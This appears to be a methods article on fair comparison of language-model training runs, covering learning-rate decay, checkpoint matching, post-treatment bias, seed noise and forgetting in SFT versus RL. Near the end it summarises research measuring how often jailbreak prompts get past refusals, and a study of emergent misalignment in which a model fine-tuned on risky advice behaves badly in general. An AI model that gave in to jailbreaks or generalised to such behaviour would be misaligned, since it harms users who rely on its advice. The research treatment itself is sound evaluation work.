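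A checkpoint that hasn't gone through learning-rate decay can look either worse or better after fine-tuning than a finished model. Because the error can go either way, researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment and need to end both models' training in the same way.

### How to finish a run at each comparison point

The most direct solution is to train a separate model on a complete schedule for each budget. This reproduces what a developer with that budget would get, but it is expensive. It is also awkward for matching by loss, because nobody knows in advance which budget will produce the target loss.

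Branched decay is a solution that uses less compute. The researcher trains one model at a constant learning rate, saves checkpoints, and then trains a copy of each one briefly while lowering the learning rate. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), this decay commonly takes 20% of a run. The table compares the compute needed to study one training method at 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens.

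| Approach | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| A complete run for each budget | 300 billion |
| One constant-rate run with four branched decays | 188 billion |
| One constant-rate run with averaged checkpoints | 160 billion |

For branched decay, the main run stops at 128 billion tokens, and the four decays add 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion. To match by loss, the researcher measures loss after each decay and pairs the finished branches, because checkpoints that match before decay may not match afterwards.

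The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes models trained with a constant learning rate and a final decay, partly to make checkpoints at different token budgets comparable. In the report's trials at 100,000 steps, a 20,000-step decay gave a lower final loss than a cosine schedule. The length of the decay mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or slightly above it. Both methods in a comparison therefore need decays of similar length, unless the decay is part of what the study is testing.

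Branches must also use the same data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, describes a run in which the mixture of training text changed and the text passages doubled in length when decay began. The loss dropped, but the results don't show how much each change contributed. The best constant rate may also depend on the length of the run, so a rate that suits the branch at 160 billion tokens may be poor for the one at 20 billion.

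Averaging checkpoints takes almost no extra compute. The researcher averages each weight across several recent checkpoints from a constant-rate run, which cancels much of the bouncing. In the example with one weight, the average of 0.9 and 1.1 is 1, where the loss is lowest.

How well averaging replaces decay depends on the method. In the 160-million-parameter model of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, averaging improved on the constant-learning-rate checkpoints but didn't reach the loss of the decayed ones. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) reports better results with PACE, an optimizer designed for averaged weights. On a 124-million-parameter model, PACE at a constant learning rate did at least as well as AdamW with decays branched off at 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget.

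An averaged model can differ from a decayed one even when their losses are similar. After quantization to 3 bits, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' averaged models had a lower loss than all the decayed ones, probably because averaging leads to flatter regions of the loss landscape. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to estimate a finished model's loss, but a risky substitute when the property being studied depends on curvature, as quantization error and forgetting seem to.

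### When the problem is mild

If a researcher compares two runs with the same schedule at the same step, both have the same learning rate and have had the same amount of decay, so a difference between them can't come from one being further through its schedule. The difference may still change by the end of training, as the optimizer rankings did, so the result applies to the models at that step and not to the finished ones.

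Two checkpoints taken while the learning rate is constant can also be compared fairly, even at different steps, if both runs use the same rate. A researcher can match them by loss without adding any decay. This works well for studying how two methods differ during training, but less well for predicting how released models will behave.

In some fine-tuning studies, a mid-run checkpoint can stand for a finished model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes runs with no learning-rate schedule and a fixed order of prompts, so each checkpoint is identical to the final model of a run that stopped at that step. The experimenters saved ten checkpoints, from 100,000 to 20 million tokens of the model's responses.

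For other runs, a researcher can check how much decay matters by finishing one or two checkpoints from each method with a short decay and measuring the property before and after. If decay changes the property by much less than the difference between the methods, mid-run checkpoints are good enough for that property. If the change is as large as that difference or larger, the comparison needs finished branches from both runs.

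## Whether matching on a result of training biases the comparison

Loss and capability are post-treatment variables, meaning that the training method affects them, and statisticians warn against holding such variables equal. Matching checkpoints on capability usually leaves the models unequal in something else, such as the amount of training or how much the random seed happened to help, and that difference can distort the result.

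### Total and direct effects

A training method can change a property of a model by making the model more capable or in some other way. The total effect includes both kinds of change, while the direct effect excludes any change that comes through capability.

In an invented example, T is 1 for a new training method and 0 for the old one. U is the amount of training, C is the model's capability and Y is the property of interest, such as a probe score:

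C = aT + U

Y = bT + cC + dU

Suppose that, at any amount of training, the new method adds a = 1 unit of capability and directly adds b = 0.5 to the property. Each unit of capability adds c = 0.3 to the property, and each unit of training adds d = 0.5 beyond what it adds through capability.

| Held equal | New method | Old method | Gap in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | U = 10, C = 11, Y = 8.8 | U = 10, C = 10, Y = 8.0 | b + ca = 0.8 |
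| Capability | U = 10, C = 11, Y = 8.8 | U = 11, C = 11, Y = 8.8 | b − da = 0 |
| Training and capability | U = 10, C = 10, Y = 8.5 | U = 10, C = 10, Y = 8.0 | b = 0.5 |

The gap at equal training is the total effect, but the gap at equal capability is zero, even though the new method raises the property by both routes. This happens because the new method reaches a capability of 11 with one unit less training, and the missing training lowers the property by exactly the 0.5 that the method adds directly. If d were 0.8, the gap at equal capability would be −0.3, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the new method lowers the property.

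Only the last row shows the direct effect of 0.5, and it requires both equal training and equal capability. No ordinary pair of checkpoints meets both conditions here, because the new method is always one unit more capable after the same training.

Comparing whole curves doesn't solve the problem. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (b + ca)T + (c + d)U,

so the training curves reveal only the two sums in brackets, both 0.8 here. The curves would look the same if b and d were 0 and c were 0.8, in which case the method would work only through capability. They would also look the same if c were 0 and b and d were 0.8, in which case capability would have no influence at all. In every case, the two methods' curves coincide when plotted against capability, but the direct effect could be 0, 0.5 or 0.8.

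To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to change capability in some other way. Tang and colleagues made their phone agents less able without retraining them, by removing the screenshots from some tasks. Suppose a researcher removed just enough information from the more able of two agents to lower its success rate to the other's. The agents would then have equal training and equal ability, and the remaining gap in safety would be the direct effect. This works only if the missing information affects safety solely by making the agent less able.

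Matching by capability gives the direct effect when d is 0, meaning that further training changes the property only by making the model more capable. This assumption is doubtful for properties such as factual knowledge, because training on more documents exposes the model to more facts.

### Luck that affects both capability and the property

Random seeds can cause a different bias. Suppose half of all runs get a lucky seed, which adds 1 unit of capability and also directly adds 0.8 to the property. A researcher trains many models with each method for 10 units and keeps only those with a capability of 11. These are the unlucky runs of the new method and the lucky runs of the old one.

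Training and capability are now equal, as in the last row of the table, but luck still differs. The gap in the property is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the new method again appears to lower the property when it actually raises it.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains this bias with an imagined trial of a civics class. A school assigns students to the class at random, and researchers later record who votes. The researchers also measure interest in politics after the class and compare turnout only among students with little interest. Students who remain uninterested despite the class are probably the hardest to interest, and many may come from poorer families, where turnout is lower anyway. The class could therefore seem to reduce voting even if it had no effect. This can happen even if interest in politics doesn't affect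 turnout, because family background affects both.

They also ran a real experiment with about 1,200 people. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court, and rated how likely they were to vote to keep Eid in office. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Participants then rated Eid's ideology. The table shows the estimated effect of the extra sentence on support for Eid, on a four-point scale.

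| People compared | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.21 |
| Everyone, adjusted for ideological distance from Eid | −0.06 |
| Only those who placed themselves close to Eid | +0.26 |
| Only those who placed themselves further away | −0.46 |

Only the first row is a valid estimate. The extra sentence made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who placed themselves close to the judge after reading it were more conservative than those who did so in the other group. The third row therefore compares different kinds of people. Montgomery and colleagues warn that the second row, which some researchers might read as the direct effect of the endorsement, is also biased, in an unknown direction.

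The mistake is common even among specialists. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 and found that 46.7% controlled for a post-treatment variable or dropped cases based on one.

There are exceptions, at least in studies where researchers can't assign the treatment themselves. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, says that adjusting may be advisable in two situations:

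- The post-treatment variable can stand in for something important that nobody measured beforehand. For example, a test score from the second year of high school might stand in for one from before high school.
- The groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment was not expected to change much.

In both situations, Rosenbaum recommends checking how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable. An outsider comparing two companies' models may be in the first situation, since loss can stand in for training data and compute that the companies keep secret. A team that trains both models knows how much training each one had, so it doesn't need a stand-in. In a fine-tuning study, the team can also match on the base model's scores from before fine-tuning, which the fine-tuning method can't have affected.

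### Scores that match by chance

Capability scores are noisy, so two models with equal scores may not be equally capable. Suppose the models trained with one method have an average score of 50, and those trained with another average 60. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between models. If the true scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has one of 5, reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. The best estimate of a model's true score is then

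expected true score = (1 − reliability) × group average + reliability × measured score.

If a researcher picks one model with a measured score of 55 from each group, the expected true scores are 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 55 = 54 for the model from the weaker group and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 55 = 56 for the model from the stronger group. A score of 55 is above the weaker group's average of 50, so it probably includes some good luck, but it is below the stronger group's average of 60, so there it probably includes some bad luck. On a second test, each model's score would tend to move back towards its own group's average, an effect called regression to the mean.

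Matching therefore reduces the gap between the methods from 10 points to 2. In general, the remaining gap is (1 − reliability) times the difference between the group averages, so a test with a reliability of 0.95 would leave a gap of half a point.

*Regression Effects*, a text on testing AI programs, gives a related example in which an experimenter runs a program on 100 problems, modifies it, and retests it only on the ten problems where it scored lowest. If some of those low scores were due to bad luck, they will tend to rise even if the modification did nothing.

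A good remedy is to use one set of measurements for selection and another for evaluation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used half of a model's responses to find the tenth of jailbreak prompts that worked best on it, then used the other half to measure how well those prompts worked. A researcher matching two runs can likewise choose the checkpoints using half of the test questions and check the match on the rest.

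Taking the first checkpoint whose score crosses a threshold causes a similar error, and its size depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2. In a slow run, the true score rises by half a point per checkpoint. Many checkpoints then have true scores just below 60, and each has a chance of crossing early. The first to cross has a true score of about 58.6 on average. In a fast run that gains 2 points per checkpoint, few checkpoints are close enough to cross by luck, and the average is about 60.5. (Both figures assume that one checkpoint in each run has a true score of exactly 60.)

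The two models seem to match at 60, but the faster learner is almost 2 points ahead. Fitting a smooth curve to each run's scores and using the point where the curve crosses 60 avoids most of this error.

### Children matched by age or by mental age

Developmental psychologists have argued about a similar choice since the 1960s. To test whether children with an intellectual disability have a particular problem with memory, for example, researchers can compare them with other children of the same age or with younger children of the same mental age. A child's mental age is the age at which an average child gets the same score on a standard test.

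Russo, Kaplan-Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Choices, challenges, and constraints*, recount how comparing children of equal age misled researchers. Those who studied attention found that children with a disability had poorer attention, those who studied memory found poorer memory, and each group concluded that the deficit it had found was the central cause of the disability. But children with lower general ability will do worse on almost any task that depends on it. The psychologist Edward Zigler therefore argued for matching by mental age, which shows whether a skill is weaker than expected for the child's general level.

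Matching children with different IQs by mental age makes their actual ages unequal. By the traditional formula, IQ = 100 × mental age / age, a child with an IQ of 60 reaches a mental age of 6 at the age of 10. That child has four more years of experience than a typical 6-year-old, just as the old method in the invented example needed an extra unit of training. The two children also develop at different rates, so their mental ages diverge again immediately afterwards, as Russo and colleagues point out.

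The result can depend on which test defines mental age. Thomas, Annaz and colleagues (2009) note in *Using Developmental Trajectories to Understand Developmental Disorders* that a researcher studying language could match on vocabulary or on grammar and might reach different conclusions. Switching to another test is hard once the researcher has recruited a comparison group matched on one test.

One proposed alternative to matching is to compare developmental trajectories. The researcher tests people of a wide range of ages and plots performance against age for each group. These plots can distinguish a late start from slow progress, or from progress that stops early. In one set of made-up data, late starters and slow developers had similar group averages, so comparing averages could not have told them apart.

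The researcher can then plot the disability group's task results against mental age on each of several tests. If the group's line moves onto the line for typical children, its performance on the task is consistent with its mental age on that test. As with training curves, this shows that two abilities are correlated but not that one causes the other. The method also needs a task that distinguishes between people across the whole age range. For a narrow age range, Thomas and colleagues consider matching the better choice.

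AI researchers can train as many models as the budget allows with either method, for exactly the same number of steps, so comparing the models at equal training gives an unbiased estimate of the method's total effect. Psychologists can't do the equivalent, because they can't give a child a disability at random or rerun a childhood.

### When equal ability is the question

Researchers who match on outcomes reply that the total effect is sometimes the wrong quantity to measure. If the Muon model's circuits differ from the AdamW model's only because the Muon model is further along, attributing the difference to the optimizer itself would repeat the error of the researchers who mistook a gap in general ability for a specific memory defect.

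Some practical questions are also about models of equal ability. Suppose a developer releases each model once it reaches a target score. In the invented example, training would stop after 10 units with the new method and 11 with the old, and the released models would have the same value of Y. The gap of 0 is the correct answer here because it is the total effect of changing methods while keeping the same stopping rule. The same argument supports matching by behaviour if developers would train until a behaviour is equally strong. It would still be wrong in both cases to say that the method has no direct effect.

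A stopping rule also avoids the bias from luck if the researcher applies it to every run. In the example with lucky and unlucky seeds, stopping every run at a capability of 11 would make the unlucky runs train longer, but none would drop out. Both methods would keep the same mix of luck, and the average gap would still be 0. The bias comes back if some runs never reach the target and the researcher leaves them out.

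Advocates of equal training and of equal capability are therefore often estimating different quantities. A study can report both, but it should say which quantity each number estimates. Even if the two numbers agree, the method may still have other effects, because a gap at equal capability can combine a direct effect with the effect of unequal training.

### Adjusting each method by its own training logs

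Loss can also make a comparison more precise without deciding which checkpoints to pair. In August 2026, Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tested a way to do this for models trained many times with different seeds. Each run's final accuracy Y is adjusted to

Y − θ × (X − average X),

where X is a figure from that run's training log and θ is the amount by which accuracy typically changes with X. Huang mainly used the loss on held-out images a third of the way through training.

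The average and θ come only from runs of the same model. Suppose a run's early loss is 0.02 above its model's average, and runs like this usually finish 0.2 points lower. The adjustment adds 0.2 points to that run's score. It subtracts points from runs with below-average early loss, so the spread shrinks while the model's average score stays the same.

Using one average for both models would be a mistake. If one model's early loss were 0.1 lower because it learns faster, the same calculation would subtract a full point from its lead, removing part of the difference the researcher wanted to measure. This is the usual problem with adjusting for a post-treatment variable.

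Huang trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, with 50 runs of each combination. The adjustment narrowed the margin of error in eight of nine comparisons between models, by 1.9% to 8.8%. With only 10 runs per model, it widened the margin in all nine, because estimating θ added more noise than the adjustment removed. Searching hundreds of logged figures for the one that best predicted accuracy also usually made things worse.

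These gains are small for such a large number of runs, and few teams can train a large language model even ten times. The result is more useful as a warning against putting both methods' losses into one regression and calling the remaining difference the effect of the method. Huang also warns against adjusting for held-out results if they were used to choose which checkpoint to report. That rules out the early-loss adjustment for studies that match by held-out loss.

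### How much the random seed changes

Two runs of the same method with different seeds will still differ after matching. If the gap between two methods is no larger than the usual gap between seeds, it is weak evidence that the methods differ.

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues measured this for jailbreaks. They used 75 base models, each with a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Three models were trained on each of 25 collections of text, differing only in their seed. The researchers gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each prompt got past the model's refusals. The table shows how closely two models agreed on which prompts worked, after a correction for sampling noise.

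| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 |
| Training text, but not seed | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed changed which jailbreaks worked far more than a new order of safety examples did. Changing the training text as well made only a little more difference. If someone compared one model from each of two collections and found that different jailbreaks worked, the difference would probably be due mostly to the seed.

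Using the same seed for both runs may not help much. When the team retrained one of the models from its original seed, tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic made the new run diverge. The correlation across runs from that seed was 0.844, much closer to the correlation for different seeds than to the one for a shared base model.

The training text mattered more for how often a model gave in overall, but seeds still added considerable noise. A single model's overall rate typically differed from the average for its training text by 3.44 percentage points. When two single models are compared, the typical error is √2 times as large, or about 4.9 points. When Chang and colleagues ranked two collections using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons reversed the order found using all six models per collection. Using three base models per collection reduces the typical error to 1.99 points for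 each average and about 2.8 points for the difference between them.

Fine-tuning studies avoid much of this noise if both methods start from the same base model, but their results may then apply only to that model. These figures come from small models in one family, and larger models may vary more or less.

A researcher can measure the noise floor of a matching procedure by applying it to two groups of runs trained with the same method. The true difference is zero, so any gap comes from seeds, noisy scores or the matching itself. Huang ran this kind of check by randomly splitting each model's 50 runs into two groups of 25, thousands of times. The 95% margin of error should include zero in about 95% of the splits, and after the adjustment it did in 94.8%. For matched checkpoints, even three extra runs of one method would give a rough idea of how large a gap can arise between identical methods.

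## What fine-tuning comparisons show at equal task performance

Researchers who compare SFT with RL usually match the models on a task score, because the two methods have no common unit of training. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, one SFT step used between 16 and 128 questions, each with a ready-made answer. One round of RL used 8 questions, and the model wrote 64 answers to each.

The methods also learn from different signals. In SFT, the model learns from every token of the example answer. GRPO, the RL algorithm in these experiments, marks each of the model's own answers right or wrong and compares the mark with the average for that question. If all 64 answers are right, or all are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. An RL run can therefore take many steps without changing the model much. At equal steps, RL might appear to preserve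 old skills only because it had taught the model little.

Matching by compute has a similar problem, because much of RL's compute goes on writing and checking answers.

### Forgetting at equal new-task scores

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in separate runs on maths problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They tested its old skills on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

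The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted old-task scores against new-task scores. For RL and SFT separately, they kept the models within 2 points of the frontier and fitted a curve to them. The curves show how much of the old skills each method preserved at any given new-task score. As the new-task score rose, old-task scores stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. In maths, even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss. On the chemistry and tool tasks, SFT's losses became steep only at high new-task scores, so the size of RL's advantage there depends on the new-task score chosen for the comparison.

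The published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for RL, so extra attempts can't explain RL's better frontier.

Although their scores were equal, the SFT models had learned from other models' answers (DeepSeek R1's for maths and GPT-4o's for chemistry), while the RL models had learned from their own. RL also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. To find out which of these differences mattered, the team compared four methods on the chemistry task.

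| Method | Source of answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting at equal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

The source of the answers made the difference. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, and the model generates new answers throughout training. Such data is called on-policy.

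### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training forgets less because it moves the model less. They measure the movement by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers:

KL = sum over answers y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)),

where p is the starting model and q the fine-tuned one. They average it over questions from the new task.

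In an invented example, a model has to say whether a pictured digit is even or odd, and naming any digit of the right kind counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the starting model gives 19% to each of the five even digits and 1% to each odd one. After fine-tuning, two models are both right 99.5% of the time:

- Model A gives 19.9% to each even digit and 0.1% to each odd one. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.07.
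- Model B gives 99.1% to the digit 0 and 0.1% to each of the others. Its KL divergence is 3.79.

The two models have the same score, but model B has moved over fifty times as far.

For a controlled test, the team first trained a small network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. RL rewarded any even digit as an answer to an even one and any odd digit as an answer to an odd one, while one version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. With about 500 results per method, forgetting plotted against KL divergence followed a single curve regardless of method (R² = 0.96). The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure.

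In another experiment, SFT used ideal labels, meaning the perfectly accurate ones that stay closest to the starting model. It forgot less than RL did, so RL's advantage on this task came from the answers it trained on.

The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. The team attributes the difference to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy.

There is also a proof that RL tends toward solutions close to the starting model. If you sample answers from a model and keep only the correct ones, you get the always-correct distribution closest to that model. The full proof assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks. It also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model to the starting one. On the toy task, KL divergence in that direction predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

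If this relation held everywhere, KL divergence would be another useful axis for comparing runs. RL and SFT would forget equally at equal KL divergence, and lower KL divergence would explain why RL forgets less at equal task scores. KL divergence can also be measured without testing old skills. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a new fine-tuning method, uses it as a stand-in for forgetting, alongside benchmark scores.

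### Tests of the KL relation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the relation on small Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each cell gives the KL divergence, then the average drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points.

| New task | SFT on the starting model's answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | RL |
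|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| General knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

RL moved the model least and caused the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But the two kinds of SFT often didn't fit this pattern. On general knowledge, the kind that moved the model further caused less forgetting, and the same mismatch appeared in four of the six comparisons between them across both models. Over all models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

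KL divergence predicts score drops especially poorly across tasks. The RL model that learned arithmetic had a KL divergence of 34.9 and lost about a point, while an SFT model that learned general knowledge had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. The team measured each divergence on prompts from the task the model was learning, so the values may not be comparable across tasks.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal got more contradictory results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (February 2026). They fine-tuned models on new documents and correlated KL divergence with forgetting of two older skills, instruction following and maths. For synthetic news stories, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55, so models with higher KL divergence tended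 to forget less.

Each of these correlations is based on only six results, and none is beyond about ±0.81, the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level with that few. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation to explain. None of the methods was RL. The study gives a reason to doubt that the relation is general, but it can't show that the relation reverses.

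In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model forgot less than an SFT model despite having a larger KL divergence. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with both methods on science questions and identified the circuit of attention heads it used to answer them. When new-task scores were below 50%, SFT and RL preserved similar shares of the original circuit. At the highest scores, RL preserved 15.8 percentage points more.

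This isn't a direct test of the KL relation, because the team measured KL divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so they compared SFT with SFT followed by RL.

KL divergence is worth plotting when the starting model and the task are the same, but it can't replace testing the model's old skills.

### How the starting model can reverse the order

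Chen and colleagues also used a simulation to ask why RL forgets less. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves along a line, centred at −3 and 3.5. They compared two training objectives that correspond roughly to SFT and RL:

- Forward KL, the counterpart of SFT, penalises the model for giving low probability to the target's answers, so the model spreads out to cover them.
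- Reverse KL, the counterpart of RL, penalises the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target, so the model can concentrate on one part of the target.

Each model was trained until it had gained 0.9 on the new task, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap with the new curve. The overlap it had lost with the old curve was then measured.

| Starting model | Loss with forward KL | Loss with reverse KL |
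|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two bell curves | 0.12 | Close to 0 |

Whether forward or reverse KL preserves more old knowledge depends on the shape of the starting model. A model with one curve can reach the new task only by moving or stretching that curve, and forward KL stretches it, which leaves more of it over the old knowledge. If the model has two curves, reverse KL moves one to the new task and leaves the other in place, while forward KL also takes probability away from the old knowledge.

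Chen and colleagues think real language models are more like the second case, since they already produce many kinds of answer. But when they started the spare curve further from the new task, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. RL's advantage may therefore shrink when a task is very unlike anything the model can already do.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes another difference between the objectives, using a similar two-part model. With SFT on new data alone, the optimal solution loses the old behaviour entirely. If a fraction of the training data shows the old behaviour, the optimal solution keeps exactly that fraction. The target for RL with a KL penalty already includes the old behaviour, so mixing old data into SFT would make the comparison fairer. The penalty can't fully explain RL's advantage, though, because Shenfeld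 and colleagues didn't use one.

In their experiments with larger language models, Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs with each method instead of matching task scores. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average performance loss on other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
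| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In three of the six rows, RL produced larger gains than SFT and less forgetting, so slower learning can't explain why it forgot less. In the other three, SFT produced larger gains, which may account for some of its forgetting. The gains are closest to equal in the Qwen knowledge result, where SFT gained 9.4 points and lost 14.6, while RL gained 8.4 and lost 0.2.

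The team did use a matched stopping point when testing a compromise between SFT and RL. They had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained it on the correct ones, stopping when its accuracy reached that of ordinary SFT. The model forgot little or nothing, so on-policy data seems to protect old skills even at equal task performance and without RL.

### Which SFT checkpoint RL has to beat

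Researchers also dispute how well SFT and RL prepare a model for unfamiliar problems. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested models on a navigation task and an arithmetic card game, then changed the rules or the images. RL models handled the changes much better than SFT models. Each RL run started from a model that had already had some SFT, because it needed this to produce answers in a stable format.

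Later studies looked at earlier SFT checkpoints and reached a different conclusion. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that performance on unfamiliar problems peaked early in SFT, for example a fifth of the way through, and then declined, while performance on familiar problems rose until the end. RL then restored some of the lost ability but somewhat reduced performance on familiar problems. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that there was always an SFT checkpoint that did better on unfamiliar problems than the RL models, and concludes that RL mostly restores ability lost in the later part of SFT.

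An invented example shows how both sides can be right.

| Model | Familiar problems | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Early SFT checkpoint | 60% | 45% |
| Final SFT checkpoint | 80% | 30% |
| RL, starting from the final SFT checkpoint | 75% | 40% |

On unfamiliar problems, RL scores 10 points higher than the final SFT checkpoint and 5 points lower than the early one. But the early checkpoint is 15 points worse on the task that training was meant to teach, so comparing it with RL is not a comparison at equal task performance. A developer who needs 75% on familiar problems could not use the early checkpoint.

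The re-analyses are also biased towards SFT if researchers choose its best checkpoint using the same scores they report. They should choose the checkpoint on one set of unfamiliar problems and make the comparison on another.

An early checkpoint may also differ from a finished model because its learning rate hasn't fully decayed. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate billion-parameter model for each length of SFT, from 1 to 32 epochs on the same 100,000 maths examples. Maths scores rose until about 8 epochs and then levelled off. Scores on code, logic, tables and common sense peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined.

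After 8 epochs of SFT, a model's maths score no longer shows how long it has trained. The 8-epoch and 32-epoch models have almost the same maths score, so a researcher could match an RL model to either one and get different results on the other tasks depending on the choice.

RL also improved the models less after many epochs of SFT. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes the same problem and links it to overconfidence, in which over-trained models put too much probability on a few tokens. Excessive SFT can therefore bias a comparison against SFT, by making it look worse on unfamiliar problems, or against RL, if RL starts from the over-trained model.

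Results from even a well-chosen checkpoint may not apply to SFT in general, because they depend heavily on the source of the example answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a large Qwen model wrote the answers. A smaller Qwen model trained on them beat the RL models on GPQA's science questions, while a Gemma model trained on the same answers lost much more of its earlier ability.

### Less forgetting or less learning

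A method can also look protective because the model learns less with it. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. The table shows their scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the synthetic news stories.

| Training | New facts | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 49.9 | 80.7 |
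| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 24.5 | 65.8 |
| LoRA at the same learning rate | 35.6 | 43.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, retuned to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 45.2 | 76.7 |
| DiSC, retuned to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 44.3 | 77.7 |

At the same learning rate, LoRA preserved 19 more points in maths than ordinary fine-tuning but taught the model fewer new facts. With a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting, ordinary fine-tuning taught about as many facts as LoRA and preserved slightly more of both old skills. So, at least for this model, LoRA's advantage in preserving old skills disappears when both methods teach about the same number of facts. The comparison isn't quite fair to LoRA, because the team didn't retune its learning rate in the same way.

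DiSC, the team's own method, trains a model to predict a sentence without the preceding sentences as well as the original model predicts it with them. DiSC taught more facts than either version of ordinary fine-tuning and preserved about as much as the retuned version, so weaker learning can't explain how much it preserved.

### Unwanted traits in safety training

Researchers can easily make the same mistake when they test a safeguard against an unwanted trait. Suppose some training data teaches both a useful skill and a bad habit, and the proposed safeguard does nothing but halve the speed of all learning.

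| Steps | Skill, no safeguard | Habit, no safeguard | Skill, safeguard | Habit, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |

The models with and without the safeguard both show the habit 20% of the time when each has reached 60% skill. The safeguard seems to cut the habit from 20% to 5% when the models are compared after 1,000 steps, but stopping training earlier would have achieved the same reduction.

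In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can partly detect whether a safeguard only slows learning. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice. In some versions, they rewrote the assistant's answers in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English. A safeguard that only slowed learning should weaken the harmless style as well as the harmful advice.

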